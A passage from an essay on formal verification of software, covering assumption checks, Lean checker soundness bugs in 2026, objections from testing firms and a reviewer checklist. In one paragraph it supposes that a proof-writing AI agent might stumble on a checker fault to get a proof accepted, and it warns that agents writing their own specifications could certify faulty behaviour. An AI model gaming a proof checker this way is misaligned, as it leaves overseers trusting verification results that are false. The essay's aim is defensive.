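Each assumption looks reasonable, but no table can satisfy all three. A verifier would therefore accept the specification and "prove" that the slot is always 7. It would also prove the sensible conclusion that the slot is inside the cache, and nobody would notice anything wrong.

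An engineer can easily check in two ways whether a proof's assumptions contradict each other. The first is to ask the tool to prove a plainly false statement, such as 0 = 1, from the assumptions alone. If it succeeds, the assumptions are contradictory. The second is to write down one realistic input and confirm that it meets every assumption. The second check is better because a solver may miss an existing contradiction. Neither check catches an assumption that holds on some servers but not others, such as a block size of exactly 64. To catch that, someone has to compare the assumptions with the production configuration.

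DeepMind used a stronger test, putting two long-fixed bugs back into test versions of Signal's code. For each bug, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the buggy version violated a symbolic security theorem. These proofs are much better evidence than failed proof attempts would have been, because agents also fail to prove theorems about correct code. They are also some evidence that the assumptions don't contradict each other, because a program violates a theorem only if it meets the theorem's assumptions and still breaks its conclusion, and no program can meet contradictory assumptions.

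Two bugs are a small sample, though, and the team knew about both. The test also concerned the symbolic theorems, so it is weaker evidence about the computational ones. An AI lab could run a larger version of the test on its own code. Most serving teams have a record of past incidents, so they can reintroduce each relevant fault and check whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification is too weak to prevent a failure the lab has already had.

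### The Lean bugs of summer 2026

A proof can also pass because the proof checker is faulty. Lean's checker had two such faults in the second half of July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a program embedded in a Lean file make the checker accept any theorem. Such programs run during checking, usually to automate parts of a proof. The July 22 release notes from Lean (2026) play down the fault because such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. The fault also didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be fraudulent.

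The second fault was more serious because it got past comparator. According to the Lean team's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it with no steps missing. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of "false", from which every other statement follows, and reported it. The developers pushed a fix within an hour.

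According to the July 28 release notes from Lean (2026), the checker had skipped some checks on certain data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees. If such a type had a parameter that its definition never used, the checker could accept something invalid.

The usual defense is a second checker that someone else wrote, because two programs are unlikely to contain the same mistake. Nanoda, an external checker for Lean, didn't have this bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the Lean bug and a separate, since-fixed bug in nanoda. A second checker therefore protects well against accidents but less well against someone trying to cheat. It is still worth running, because later Lean release notes describe faults that get past comparator unless the user also runs an external checker.

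Other parts of a proof tool can fail too. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a short, nonsensical proof with blue check marks beside it. The cause was a bug in a Lean function that extracts part of a string. The function is outside the proof checker. The company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

For a lab checking its own work, a fault in the checker is still far less likely than a mistake in the specification. But AI models helped find all three of these faults, and labs now use similar models to write proofs. An agent that tries thousands of ways to get a proof accepted might come across such a fault without being asked to look for one. The lab can easily address this by keeping the finished proof and checking it again whenever the checker is fixed.

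### The objections from Antithesis and Proofcraft

Will Wilson of Antithesis objects that his company's tests have found bugs in verified code. How much this counts against proofs depends on where the bugs were. If they were in unverified parts, as with the compression library, the theorems were true but covered too little. If they violated a supposedly proved property, the specification or something else in the trusted base was wrong.

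Either way, the user gets a faulty program, so Wilson is right that a program with a proof still needs testing. Tests are also the best way to check some of a proof's assumptions, as when AWS compares its Trainium model with real chips. But testing misses bugs too, such as the faults that Anthropic and Theorem's proofs exposed in libraries that already had fuzz tests.

The founders of Proofcraft, a company that grew out of the seL4 team, worry instead that machine-written specifications may give people false security. Take the 8-bit counter from the previous section, which wraps to 0 while 256 requests are still using the block. An agent that reads the code and writes a specification to match might state that the counter equals the number of requests holding the block, modulo 256. This is true, and the agent could prove it, which would give the lab a machine-checked proof of the faulty behavior.

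DeepMind's researchers largely agree. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports Chaudhuri's view that AI shouldn't generate both the goals and the proofs, because it would then be writing its own exams. The researchers instead started from Signal's security goals rather than its code, and had experts approve each statement. This is a good approach for Signal because cryptographers have spent decades refining definitions like forward secrecy, and an expert can recognize a bad one.

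It is less convincing for an AI lab's own software, where a reviewer has no standard text to compare with the agent's version. Reviewers may also approve a plausible statement too easily, especially near the end of 26,000 lines. A lab can measure how often this happens by planting a few errors in a specification and counting how many its reviewers catch. If they miss half, the lab should trust its machine-written specifications much less, however long the proofs are.

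### A checklist for reviewers

1. Read the final theorem, then try to think of a useless program that would satisfy it. If that is easy, ask for a stronger property.
2. Write down one realistic input that meets every assumption. For each assumption, find out who keeps it true in production.
3. Compare the verified build with the deployed one, including the compiler version, the settings and the processor.
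4. Ask how anyone has compared the machine model with real hardware, and whether it covers threads, rounding and timing if those matter.
5. Have the tool list all axioms and unfinished steps. Then run the proof again with the current proof checker and, if possible, a second one.
6. Find out who wrote the specification and who reviewed it. At least one reviewer should know the system well and have had no part in the proof.
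7. Put old bugs back and make sure that the proof fails.
8. List the code that the proof doesn't cover, and check that someone tests it.
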